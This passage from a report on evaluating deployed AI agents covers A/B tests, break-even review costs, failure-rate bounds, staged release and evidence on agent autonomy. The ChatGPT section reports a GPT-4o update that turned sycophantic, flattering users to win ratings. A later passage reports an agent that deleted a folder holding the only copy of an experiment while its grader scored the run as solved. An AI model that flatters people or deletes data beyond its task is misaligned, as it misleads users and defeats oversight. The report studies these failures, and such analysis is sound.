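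Stoianov and colleagues note that a conversation can close without resolving the customer's problem. The published totals don't show how many of the customers who wrote again had been in conversations that closed without an operator. The share of conversations that closed without an operator and led to no further contact within five days could therefore be from 41% to 60% for the agent, and from 21% to 57% for the old bot. That share would be a better target than the closure rate, and a company can calculate it from its own records.

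After the test, T-Tech monitored the agent. Over the next four full weeks, the agent closed 84% to 88% of conversations without an operator, but average satisfaction was about 4.1, down from 4.38. The mix of customers may have changed, or the agent may have got worse. Keeping a small share of customers on the old bot would have helped to show which had happened.

### Faster chats and lower ratings at Alibaba

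Most of the measures moved in the same direction at T-Tech, but not at Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to work as usual or to supervise an agent that handled standard requests. On those requests, chats became 17% shorter and the share of customers who came back within seven days hardly changed, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

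The agent finished about a third of its chats with no human help. These chats were 65% shorter than similar chats handled by people and led to about as many repeat contacts, but customers rated them 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the agent communicated. A team that tracked only chat length and repeat contacts would have judged the agent a success. The agent used 2024 technology, so the size of the ratings drop may not apply to current agents.

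The chats the workers still handled themselves became slightly faster and earned ratings 0.09 points higher, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare. Alibaba could detect this because it randomized workers. If it had randomized customers, the same workers would have served both groups, and the group without the agent would have benefited too. T-Tech's test randomized customers, so it could have missed such an effect.

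### Do offline scores predict live results?

A small team could skip most A/B tests if offline scores predicted live results, as they seem to have done at Nubank. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 versions of the card-delivery agent and found that those with fewer failures in offline tests generally had higher customer satisfaction. The best versions cut the offline failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by 37 points on Nubank's scale. But the first version could only search help pages and transfer customers to a person, while later ones could track a card and order a replacement, so almost any sensible test would rank those versions correctly.

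T-Tech had to choose between two versions of the same model. One had extra training to answer in the style of human operators, and a model judge preferred its answers in 74% of the comparisons that weren't ties. On live traffic, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the other. The judge had agreed with human graders, so sounding like an operator probably mattered less than the team expected.

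The difference may also come from what the tests measured. Nubank's judges checked for specific failures, such as not checking the delivery data, whereas T-Tech's judge scored resemblance to a template. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but a team can check its own tests by recording the offline score and the live result for every version it releases.

### Verdicts that arrive weeks later

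Some results take so long to arrive that even a large A/B test can't measure them quickly. Suppose an agent prepares 100 insurance requests in a week. Two weeks later, the insurer has decided 60 of them and approved 54, which is 90%. If the other 40 are more complicated and the insurer approves only half, the final rate is 74%. Comparing the insurer's early decisions on a new version's requests with the complete record for an old version would make the new version look better than it is.

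The team should compare the two versions using requests of the same age, for example 30 days after submission, and report undecided requests separately. In the meantime, an expert can check whether requests are complete, and the team can count how often the insurer asks for missing documents. These early measures are useful only if they predict approvals, which the team can check once the decisions arrive. If it takes four weeks to collect enough requests and six more for the last decisions to arrive, the team gets the result after ten weeks and may have already replaced the version it tested.

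T-Tech would have overestimated its agent's benefit if it had stopped counting repeat contacts after two days. The agent's repeat contact rate was 5.2 points below the old bot's after 48 hours, but only 2.9 points below after five days. Some customers had apparently only delayed their return, perhaps because the agent had told them to wait for a bonus.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

The best-known failure of live testing involved a chatbot, not an agent. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

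The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model based on the offline and A/B results despite the testers' vague unease.

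By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The A/B test was also a weaker check than it appeared. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped train the model, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but would not have exposed the problem. The retailer would face the same risk if it tuned its agent on customer ratings and then used those ratings to decide whether to release it, since customers like getting refunds they aren't entitled to.

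OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behavior problems, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates with volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. These are sensible responses, but OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happens often, blocking a release whenever testers feel uneasy would stop many good updates. It might be better to delay the release until someone has turned the unease into a specific test.

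### Whether people keep using the agent

When employees can choose whether to use an agent, a team can also look at adoption. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, notes that an agent can pass every benchmark and its intended users can still abandon it. Ordinary usage counts can hide this. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts someone as active after one deliberate action in 28 days, so it groups people who tried the assistant once with people who depend on it. Young cites tracking of more than 120,000 workers in which 82% of AI users kept using the tools from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% had made them a consistent part of their work.

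Young proposes following groups of employees through five stages, from noticing a tool to relying on it, but has so far tested the thresholds for each stage only on simulated employees. Even a good measure of adoption wouldn't show whether the agent's work is correct. People may use a poor agent because their manager expects it, or avoid a good one because nobody has shown them how to use it. Measuring adoption is also nearly meaningless for the retailer's customers, who must use the refund agent to get their money back.

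### Experiment tools for agents

Live experiments are becoming easier to run. In November 2026, InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* reported that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had added a way to compare agent versions on real traffic. The company already had a general A/B testing product. According to Techzine's *Datadog launches Experiments for A/B testing in observability*, that product combines business results with technical monitoring, so teams don't have to piece them together from separate tools.

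A product launch shows that a vendor expects demand, but it doesn't show that many teams already run such experiments. It suggests that agent testing is moving closer to web practice, where companies routinely try changes on some users first. Large deployments will benefit most, because better software doesn't give a small team more conversations to compare.

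## How much evidence does it take to let an agent act without review?

Suppose a clerk must approve every refund that the retailer's agent proposes. Each check takes three minutes and costs about $2, so checking 10,000 requests a week costs about $20,000. Before dropping the check, the retailer needs to know how low the agent's failure rate must be for that to save money, and how many runs it takes to show that the rate is that low.

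### The break-even failure rate

Let c be the cost of reviewing one case, L the average loss from an unreviewed error, and p the agent's failure rate. If reviewers catch every error, review costs c per case and skipping it costs p × L on average. Skipping review therefore pays when:

p < c / L

If reviewing a request costs $2 (c) and the average error costs $100 (L), review is worthwhile when the agent fails on more than 2% of requests. If the average error costs $2,000, the threshold drops to 0.1%. Reviewing the retailer's 10,000 weekly requests would cost $20,000. At $100 per error, an agent that fails on 3% of requests would lose the retailer $30,000 a week, so review would be worthwhile. At a 1% failure rate, the losses would be $10,000, half the cost of review.

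Factories have long used a similar rule. The statistician W. E. Deming derived a criterion for deciding whether a plant should inspect every incoming part or none. Papadakis, who worked in manufacturing inspection, stressed in 1985 that the rule assumes a stable process, with continuous monitoring to keep out batches made while something was wrong. An agent may not be a stable process if its provider can change the model overnight.

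Partial checking can also work better than checking everything or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts with planted errors, using 25 drafts for each amount of checking. One lookup took 3 minutes and caught 32% of the errors, while nine lookups took 27 minutes and caught all of them. Each missed error meant a loss of 600 minutes. Full checking therefore saves time over no checking when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts are faulty. One lookup saves time once the rate passes 3/(0.32 × 600), or 1.6%, and saves more than full checking does until the rate reaches about 5.9%. The retailer's clerk might likewise check only the amount and the eligibility result.

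### Reviewers who miss errors

If reviewers catch only a share d of errors, the threshold rises to c / (d × L). In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which reviewers of scientific papers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted.

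If the clerk catches only 44% of errors, the agent error rate below which the retailer should drop review rises from 2% to 4.5%. It rises to 6.7% if the clerk also wrongly blocks 10% of good refunds and each of those costs $10 to sort out. Poor review is worth dropping only because it prevents so little loss. The agent is no safer, and improving the review may be better than dropping it.

The $2 may also be too low. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of delay, because another customer waits while a clerk reads a safe refund.

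### Showing that the agent is below the threshold

The arithmetic of spot checks also works in reverse. If n independent runs contain no failure, setting (1 − p)^n to 5% and solving for p gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≤ 3 / n

The retailer therefore needs about 150 clean runs to show a rate below 2%, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same rule to safety tests and gives 299 as the number of clean trials needed to show a rate below 1%.

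A good agent will often fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1%, half the $100 threshold of 2%, it has only a 22% chance of 150 clean runs. The team can allow some failures, but then it needs more runs. To have an 80% chance of showing that this agent is below 2%, the team needs about 1,000 runs. For an agent with a true rate of 0.05% and a threshold of 0.1%, it needs about 20,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes the same steep growth in the number of runs needed as the observed failure rate gets close to the limit, in tests of software trained by trial and error.

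The retailer receives 20,000 requests in two weeks. A team with 200 requests a week would need almost two years to receive that many, so its agent could be good enough to act without review long before the team had the evidence to show it.

If reviewers notice only 44% of failures, the bound becomes 3 / (0.44n), and meeting the two thresholds takes about 340 and 6,800 runs in which reviewers notice no failures.

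A retailer that cared only about average cost wouldn't need 95% confidence. It could drop review as soon as its best estimate fell below the threshold, and restore it if losses grew. That is reasonable when errors are cheap and visible, but much less so when one error could cost more than years of review. Teams have no common standard, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that practitioners set acceptable failure rates project by project.

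### Rare and severe failures

Rare failures can cost more in total than common ones, so the cost of a typical failure can be misleading. Suppose 1% of requests fail at a cost of $100 each, and one in 10,000 triggers a chain of wrong payments that costs $50,000. The ordinary failures cost an average of $1 per request and the rare one adds $5, so review at $2 per request is worth paying for even though the overall failure rate is only about 1%. But a test of 150 runs would almost certainly miss the rare failure. For that failure alone, review breaks even at a rate of $2/$50,000, or 1 in 25,000, and it takes about 75,000 clean runs to show that the true rate is lower.

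A team may not know which types of failure to look for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) worked out when new types of failure have become rare enough for a team to stop testing. Unlike the 3/n bound, theirs stays valid if the team checks it after every run. They tested it on records of real coding sessions, using a language model to sort the failures into 538 types. On average, they needed 3,045 labeled sessions to show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new type. With a cheap automatic labeler and random audits, they needed only 896 trusted labels, but 8,943 sessions.

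Even this method treats all failures alike. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage. The retailer can limit the damage directly. If the payment system rejects any agent refund above $100 and stops paying agent refunds once they total $5,000 in a day, the team knows the most it can lose in refunds each day without having to observe a disaster first.

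The definition of a clean run also matters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) describes a run that the grader scored as solved even though the agent had run out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment.

### Failures that cluster

The 3/n bound also assumes independent runs. A team that runs 50 test tasks 60 times each has 3,000 runs, but they cover only 50 different requests. Even if the agent succeeds on every run, the team has learned rather little about how it will handle a new customer's request.

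Live traffic has a milder version of this problem. Suppose 3,000 clean refunds cover 300 products, with ten refunds each. If runs are correlated within a product, dividing n by the following factor gives the effective number of independent runs:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per product and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the 3,000 runs count as about 1,580 and the bound is 0.19% instead of 0.1%. If a product's refunds always succeed or fail together, the 3,000 runs count as 300 and the bound is 1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a proposal for testing software that reads financial documents, recommends resampling at the highest independent level, such as the customer or supplier.

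### Errors that compound over steps

An agent handling a refund takes about six steps, but other agents take dozens. If each step has a 99% chance of success and errors are independent and never corrected, a 10-step run succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99^10) and a 50-step run about 61%. To keep the failure rate of 50-step runs below 2%, each step would have to succeed about 99.96% of the time.

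Neither assumption holds for real agents. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which people had marked the first mistake. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. At that recovery rate, success in the 50-step example would rise from 61% to about 73%.

Mistakes also clustered, with a wrong step making the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Clustering puts the mistakes in fewer runs, so slightly more runs have none. If 1% of all steps are wrong and the multiplier is 12, about 64% of 50-step runs contain no mistake, compared with 61% if mistakes were independent.

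How well agents recover from mistakes depends on the kind of work. Software engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment returned useful errors, while computer-use agents noticed more of theirs but stayed stuck. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), computer-use agents took over their own failed runs without hints, and even the strongest agent left more than 76% of them unrepaired. These runs were harder than average because the agent had already failed them once.

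The trace often already contains useful evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The kettle refund failed in the same way.

The team can make the release decision by counting failures over whole runs, without using the compounding formula. It needs the formula, or something better, only to predict how often the agent will fail on jobs longer than those it has tested. Three thousand refunds processed without a failure are weak evidence about an agent that takes 50 steps to reconcile a supplier's invoices.

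### Evidence that expires

Earlier runs no longer count as evidence once the agent changes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* would require a new qualification after any change to the model, prompt, validation rules or risk threshold. New kinds of input would also trigger a review.

If evidence lasts about five weeks, as the very rough estimate for the interview agent Zara suggested, a team with 200 cases a week never has more than 1,000 current runs. Even if all of them are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, so the team can't show from live cases alone that the rate is below 0.1%. The retailer would have 50,000 current runs, if it could afford to label them.

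### The cheapest oversight that meets a target

A team can review only part of an agent's work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the cheapest review policy that meets a chosen reliability target. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services.

They tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the record, chose one of four verdicts and stated its confidence. The policy accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

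share accepted × success rate of accepted cases + share reviewed × success rate of reviewers

The researchers picked each system's threshold on 375 cases, aiming five points above the target to allow for luck, then tested it unchanged on the other 375. A policy qualified only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reached the target.

At a target of 76%, 15 of the 16 systems qualified, although one did so only by sending every case to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. GLM-5.2 would have needed review on only 10.9% of cases, but it failed because the lower bound on its estimated reliability of 76.2% was 72.5%.

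Chatrath and colleagues assumed that hypothetical clinicians would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, and the comparison depends heavily on that number. If clinicians got 95% right, GPT-5.4 would need review on 29.3% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 25.6%. At 80%, the figures would be 68.8% and 41.6%. A fixed rate also overstates clinicians' accuracy on the reviewed cases if cases that are hard for an agent are hard for clinicians too.

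A 76% target is low for work of this kind. The reported figures imply that about 16% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that skipped review were wrong. Reviewers with a 10% error rate would reduce that by about six points. By the break-even rule, reviewing those cases too would be worthwhile if an error cost more than about 16 times as much as a review. READY can include a limit on severe losses, but this test did not use one. The test also covered only one workflow, with review at the end. If a person steps in halfway, the rest of the run changes, so the team has to test each policy by running it.

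Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, applied a similar idea to six kinds of financial document work, allowing errors in up to 1% of the output. When tools stated no confidence, all of their output needed review, which is nearly true by definition because reviewers had no basis for choosing what to skip. Asking for sources and a confidence level cut the share of output that needed review to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. The documents were mostly synthetic and cleaner than real ones.

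### Releasing an agent in stages

Full review produces the labels that a team needs to justify less review, so a team can collect evidence while limiting what the agent may do. For the retailer, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence for the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | read requests and record the refund it would propose | how often it disagrees with clerks, and who was right |
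| Suggestions | propose refunds that a clerk approves or corrects | correction rate, review time, share of errors clerks catch |
| Reversible actions | issue small store credits that the retailer can cancel | actual outcomes, cost of errors, success of reversals |
| Other actions | pay cash refunds, one category at a time | continuing audits and losses |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a similar order but doesn't test it. Some of the evidence can be collected even earlier, before a company has an agent. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) did this by using a company's purchasing log to estimate how much human work different levels of reliability would require.

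The read-only stage costs little and can't harm a customer, but it can't show what happens when a payment fails or a customer argues. An expert also has to settle disagreements between the agent and the clerk, because the clerk may have been wrong.

The retailer can get the numbers for the break-even rule from the suggestion stage. It can find c by timing the reviews, and d by slipping 100 wrong proposals into the queue, with payment blocked, and counting how many the clerks catch. Ordinary approvals are weaker evidence because a busy clerk may approve whatever appears, so a second clerk should decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's proposals.

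The team gets its first direct measurement of L from reversible actions. A wrong store credit that the retailer cancels the same day might cost $5, which puts the break-even rate at 40%, so the agent can start acting on very little evidence. This depends on the retailer being able to cancel the credit in practice, and a customer may spend it within minutes. Holding each credit for a day would make it easier to reverse but would slow the service.

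Cash refunds need separate evidence for each product category, because a clean record on kettles is weak evidence about gift cards. With ten categories and a 2% threshold, the agent needs about 150 clean runs in each. Once the agent acts alone, the clerks stop labeling its runs, so the retailer has to keep paying for a random audit. Auditing 200 runs a week would keep the weekly bound at 1.5% if all were clean. A new model should go back at least one stage until the team has fresh results.

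Some actions may always need review. Papadakis reports that manufacturers aimed to improve each process until they could stop full inspection, but in several of the examples full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

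## Is weak evaluation or limited capability what keeps autonomy low?

A retailer that uses an agent to handle refunds may still have a clerk approve each one, either because the agent makes too many mistakes or because the agent is already good enough and the retailer can't tell. In the first case the retailer should wait for a better model, and in the second it should spend the money on tests. Some of the evidence on which case is more common is suggestive, but none of it is conclusive.

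### How much agents do on their own

The most detailed figures on deployed autonomy come from 2025 and describe agents built on older models. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent ran before a person stepped in. Of the 60 people who answered, 68% said about ten at most, including 47% who said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows, where engineers set the order of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent works out how to do each task but can't change the plan.

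A low step count doesn't always mean close supervision. The refund agent needs about six steps per request, so it could be among the 68% even if no clerk checked its work. Still, agents at the research stage ran considerably more steps than deployed ones, and Pan and colleagues think teams reduce the number of steps as they approach deployment.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's API. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, which is probably an overestimate because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

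The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 140 of its readers and panel members in August 2026. Plumb (2026) reports the results in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Among respondents whose organizations ran autonomous agents, 32% already let some low-risk agents change live software without human review. Another 24% were building toward this, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

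### Three retailers who keep the clerk

The break-even rule helps to state the competing explanations precisely. Review costs $2 per request, and each of three retailers keeps its clerk for a different reason:

| | Cost of an error | Break-even failure rate | True failure rate | Upper bound the retailer can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak evaluation | $100 | 2% | 0.5% | 6%, from 50 clean runs |
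| Limited capability | $100 | 2% | 5% | 6%, from 1,000 graded runs |
| High stakes | $10,000 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 1%, from 1,000 graded runs |

The retailer with weak evaluation could do without the clerk today if it knew what its agent could do, while the retailer with the weaker agent would lose money by doing so. In a survey, both would say they can't show a failure rate below 2%, and both might blame "reliability".

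Limited capability is also part of the reason high stakes keep autonomy low. An agent that failed once in 10,000 requests would be good enough even if each error cost $10,000. But a lower failure rate wouldn't help if the law requires a person to sign, or if the security department refuses to give software the password to the payment system.

If evaluation is the obstacle, we would expect people to give an unchanged agent more freedom as they learn about it, and to give agents the most freedom where their work is quick to check. If capability is the obstacle, freedom should increase when better models arrive and should be greatest on the tasks that models do best. If the stakes matter most, the same agent should have more freedom to issue a store credit than to make a bank transfer.

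### Which part of evaluation is missing

Weak evaluation can mean that a team has no record of what its agent did, no way to score the record, or no knowledge of the right answer. Missing records can't be the usual problem, since 94% of organizations with agents in production told LangChain they had some form of observability.

Scoring is less common, and few teams are satisfied with the tools for it. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a survey by a company that sells reliability software, found that fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their observability and evaluation tools. Software can fix part of this problem. In the survey that Pogorelec described, some IT teams couldn't measure the quality of their agents' outage diagnoses. They could start by recording each diagnosis next to the cause that engineers later found.

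Tools that score an agent's traces are easier to buy than the right answers to check its work against. In a June 2026 survey by VentureBeat, republished in Machine Learning Times, the weakness respondents cited most often was that evaluations don't match real outcomes, and only one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation. A company can score every trace and still have this problem. The insurance agent's team, for example, would still have to wait weeks for the insurer's decisions. Teams doing work like this seem to lack the right answers. For outage diagnosis and refunds, where the answers turn up within days, probably nobody has connected them to the traces.

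### Does experience with an agent lead to more freedom?

The strongest evidence for the evaluation explanation comes from Anthropic's study, which also followed people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

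This rise was smooth, even though new models came out during the period. Anthropic argues that if capability alone set autonomy, each release should have caused a sharp jump. It concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

The smooth rise rules out only a simple version of the capability explanation. People don't all try a new model on the day it comes out, and they need time to discover what it can do. Better models can also shorten the longest stretches by finishing the same job faster, while people who trust the model give it bigger jobs, which lengthens them. Anthropic acknowledges both effects and says product improvements may also have contributed. The longest stretches then became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work. Because the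 length of these stretches changes with the mix of users, it is a rough guide to what models can handle.

The study's data on individual users is more persuasive. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for trouble, as people would if they had learned from experience where the agent goes wrong.

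There are at least three other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting. People who liked the agent early on are more likely to reach 750 sessions. Everyone in this part of the study had signed up after September 19, 2025, so their later sessions were also more recent and sometimes used a newer model. More capable models could therefore account for part of the apparent effect of experience.

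Anthropic also offers two figures from its own staff as evidence of an overhang. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But this is what the capability explanation predicts, because people have less reason to step in when the agent succeeds more often.

The study then compares its 42-minute figure for the longest stretches with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic rightly warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure measures how long a person would need, and an agent could complete a five-hour task in 20 minutes. The model also succeeds on tasks of that length only half the time, and few teams would leave an agent unattended at that rate.

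Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions because it sells the models and earns more when agents do more work. It also uses the study to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. But it was unusually open about the study's limits, and nobody outside the company could have collected data like this.

Deployed agents can also lag behind what models can do because companies upgrade slowly. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October VentureBeat survey in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of these, 70% needed at least a few weeks of more engineering work, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found the swap close to a configuration change. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept old models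 running next to new ones because the new ones broke its workflows. With a new leading model every few months, such a company would always be behind. Better tests would shorten the delay, but some of the work is rewriting prompts and code fitted to the old model.

### Why coding can't decide the question

Coding looks like a natural test of whether weak evaluation keeps autonomy low. Anthropic's researchers note that people can test and compare software before releasing it, whereas checking an agent's work in law or medicine may take as much expertise as doing it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field had more than a few percent, but the tool-call count overstates coding's share of deployments because coding agents make many calls per job.

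The interviews by Pan and colleagues offer similar evidence. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, without a fixed workflow. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and its changes had to pass rigorous automated checks before going further. The same team was one of the seven that lacked adequate test sets and relied on expert review while building them. It couldn't properly measure its agent's overall success rate, but it could check each change and contain a bad one. This is a single case, but it suggests that a good check on every output can do more to allow autonomy than a good estimate of the average success rate.

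Coding also has almost every other advantage. It is one of the things models do best, and engineers can usually undo a bad change by restoring the previous version. The people supervising the agent are programmers, who were the first to build such tools and are unusually well placed to fix them. The evaluation, capability and stakes explanations all predict that coding agents should have the most autonomy, so their greater autonomy isn't evidence for one explanation over the others.

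Tests may also lead people to give agents more freedom than the evidence justifies. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Agent-written code was hard to review, and some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. But METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass tests. If the evaluation explanation is right about coding, it may be because tests make people confident, whether or not they should be.

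### Success rates inside OpenAI

A better way to test the capability explanation is to look at a company with excellent models, expert users and plenty of ways to check the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks for the company's own staff without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

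| Task | Period | Completed without human help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work that takes a person 2–4 hours | March → October | 23% → 46% |
| Work that takes a person 4–8 hours | March → October | 13% → 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October | 25% |

These success rates are far too low for unattended work on most tasks of this length. By the break-even rule, when 54% of tasks fail, checking every result is worthwhile if an unnoticed failure costs more than about twice as much as a check. Even for monitoring, where the agent succeeds 79% of the time, skipping the check makes sense only if a failure costs less than about five times as much as a check. Better tests would give the researchers a more precise estimate of the failure rate but would not lower it.

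The gap between agents' 25% success rate on model-serving code and their 79% rate on watching training runs for problems is also hard to explain by weak evaluation, because engineers can run serving code and measure its speed. A company would be making a mistake if it gave agents equal freedom on both tasks.

But the measure depends on researchers' behavior as well as the agent's capability. A task counts as a success only if nobody intervened, so a researcher who stepped in too early would lower the score of an agent that was about to succeed. According to The Rundown AI's description of OpenAI's September report, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents. If they assigned harder work as the models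 improved, the true gain since March is larger than the table shows.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the OpenAI data, along with similar data from Google, to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He compares "task horizons", the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizon that benchmark scores imply is 33 times the one OpenAI observed for its own staff's work, and 41 times Google's. He puts the best horizon implied by benchmarks on September 1 at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. OpenAI's own 80% horizon would then be:

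26.7 hours / 133 ≈ 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes

If this is even roughly right, much of the apparent overhang disappears. Anthropic inferred unused capability partly by comparing a benchmark result with what people do in practice, and Naam's figures suggest that the benchmark was the wrong measure. Critics have objected that some tasks researchers assign may be impossible and that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of the ones he studied. The ratios also depend on converting scores from one index into task lengths, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. But the gap is large enough that it could remain even after substantial corrections.

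METR expects to have more trouble providing a measure of model capabilities. The title of its November update describes AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI's tasks take a person hours, while a refund takes minutes, so agents might still have unused capability on short routine jobs, though there is less evidence about these. T-Tech's support agent handled simple questions about a referral program, and experts still found at least one error in 9.3% of its conversations. At that rate, the retailer with the 2% threshold should keep its clerk, although not every error costs $100.

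### What the builders blame

Pan and colleagues asked survey respondents to rank their challenges, and 11 of the 29 who answered (38%) put "core technical performance" first. The sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 56%. The result also doesn't clearly support the capability explanation, because the category covers reliability, scalability, speed and computing resources. Testing belongs to another category, "system integration and validation", which also includes security and connecting to old software. Respondents whose agents worked well but who couldn't prove it might have put either category first.

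Most of them probably weren't thinking of speed, since only about 15% of respondents to a separate question called latency a critical obstacle to deployment.

The interviews separate the causes a little better. Pan and colleagues found three recurring problems with reliability and listed the teams that had each one. Seven teams lacked adequate test coverage. Five had agents that made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, especially when the work combined different kinds of data. Another five had to limit what the agent did because of old systems, security or compliance. The lists overlap, and together they cover 12 of the 20 teams:

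| Problems | Teams |
| --- | --- |
| Test coverage only | 4 |
| Task complexity only | 2 |
| Old systems, security or compliance only | 2 |
| More than one | 4 |

Test coverage is the most common problem, but only by a small margin, and eight teams appear on none of the lists. When interviewees explained why they limited the number of steps, they instead mentioned complex problems, unpredictable planning by the agent, and latency, which are closer to capability than to evaluation. However, two teams said that ordinary models already met their needs, so they had no reason to train their own.

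Builders may not be the best judges of whether weak evaluation or limited capability keeps autonomy low. An engineer who sees an agent fail in a new way will remember the failure, but is less likely to notice that nobody has counted how often it happens.

### Permissions, security and the cost of a mistake

Teams sometimes limit an agent because of the harm one mistake could do, however rarely it fails. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access to data. One of these agents, which handles server incidents, can propose a fix but not make it. About half of the deployed agents in the survey served a company's own employees, and interviewees said they often started with these users because mistakes matter less and a colleague can step in. In the survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data.

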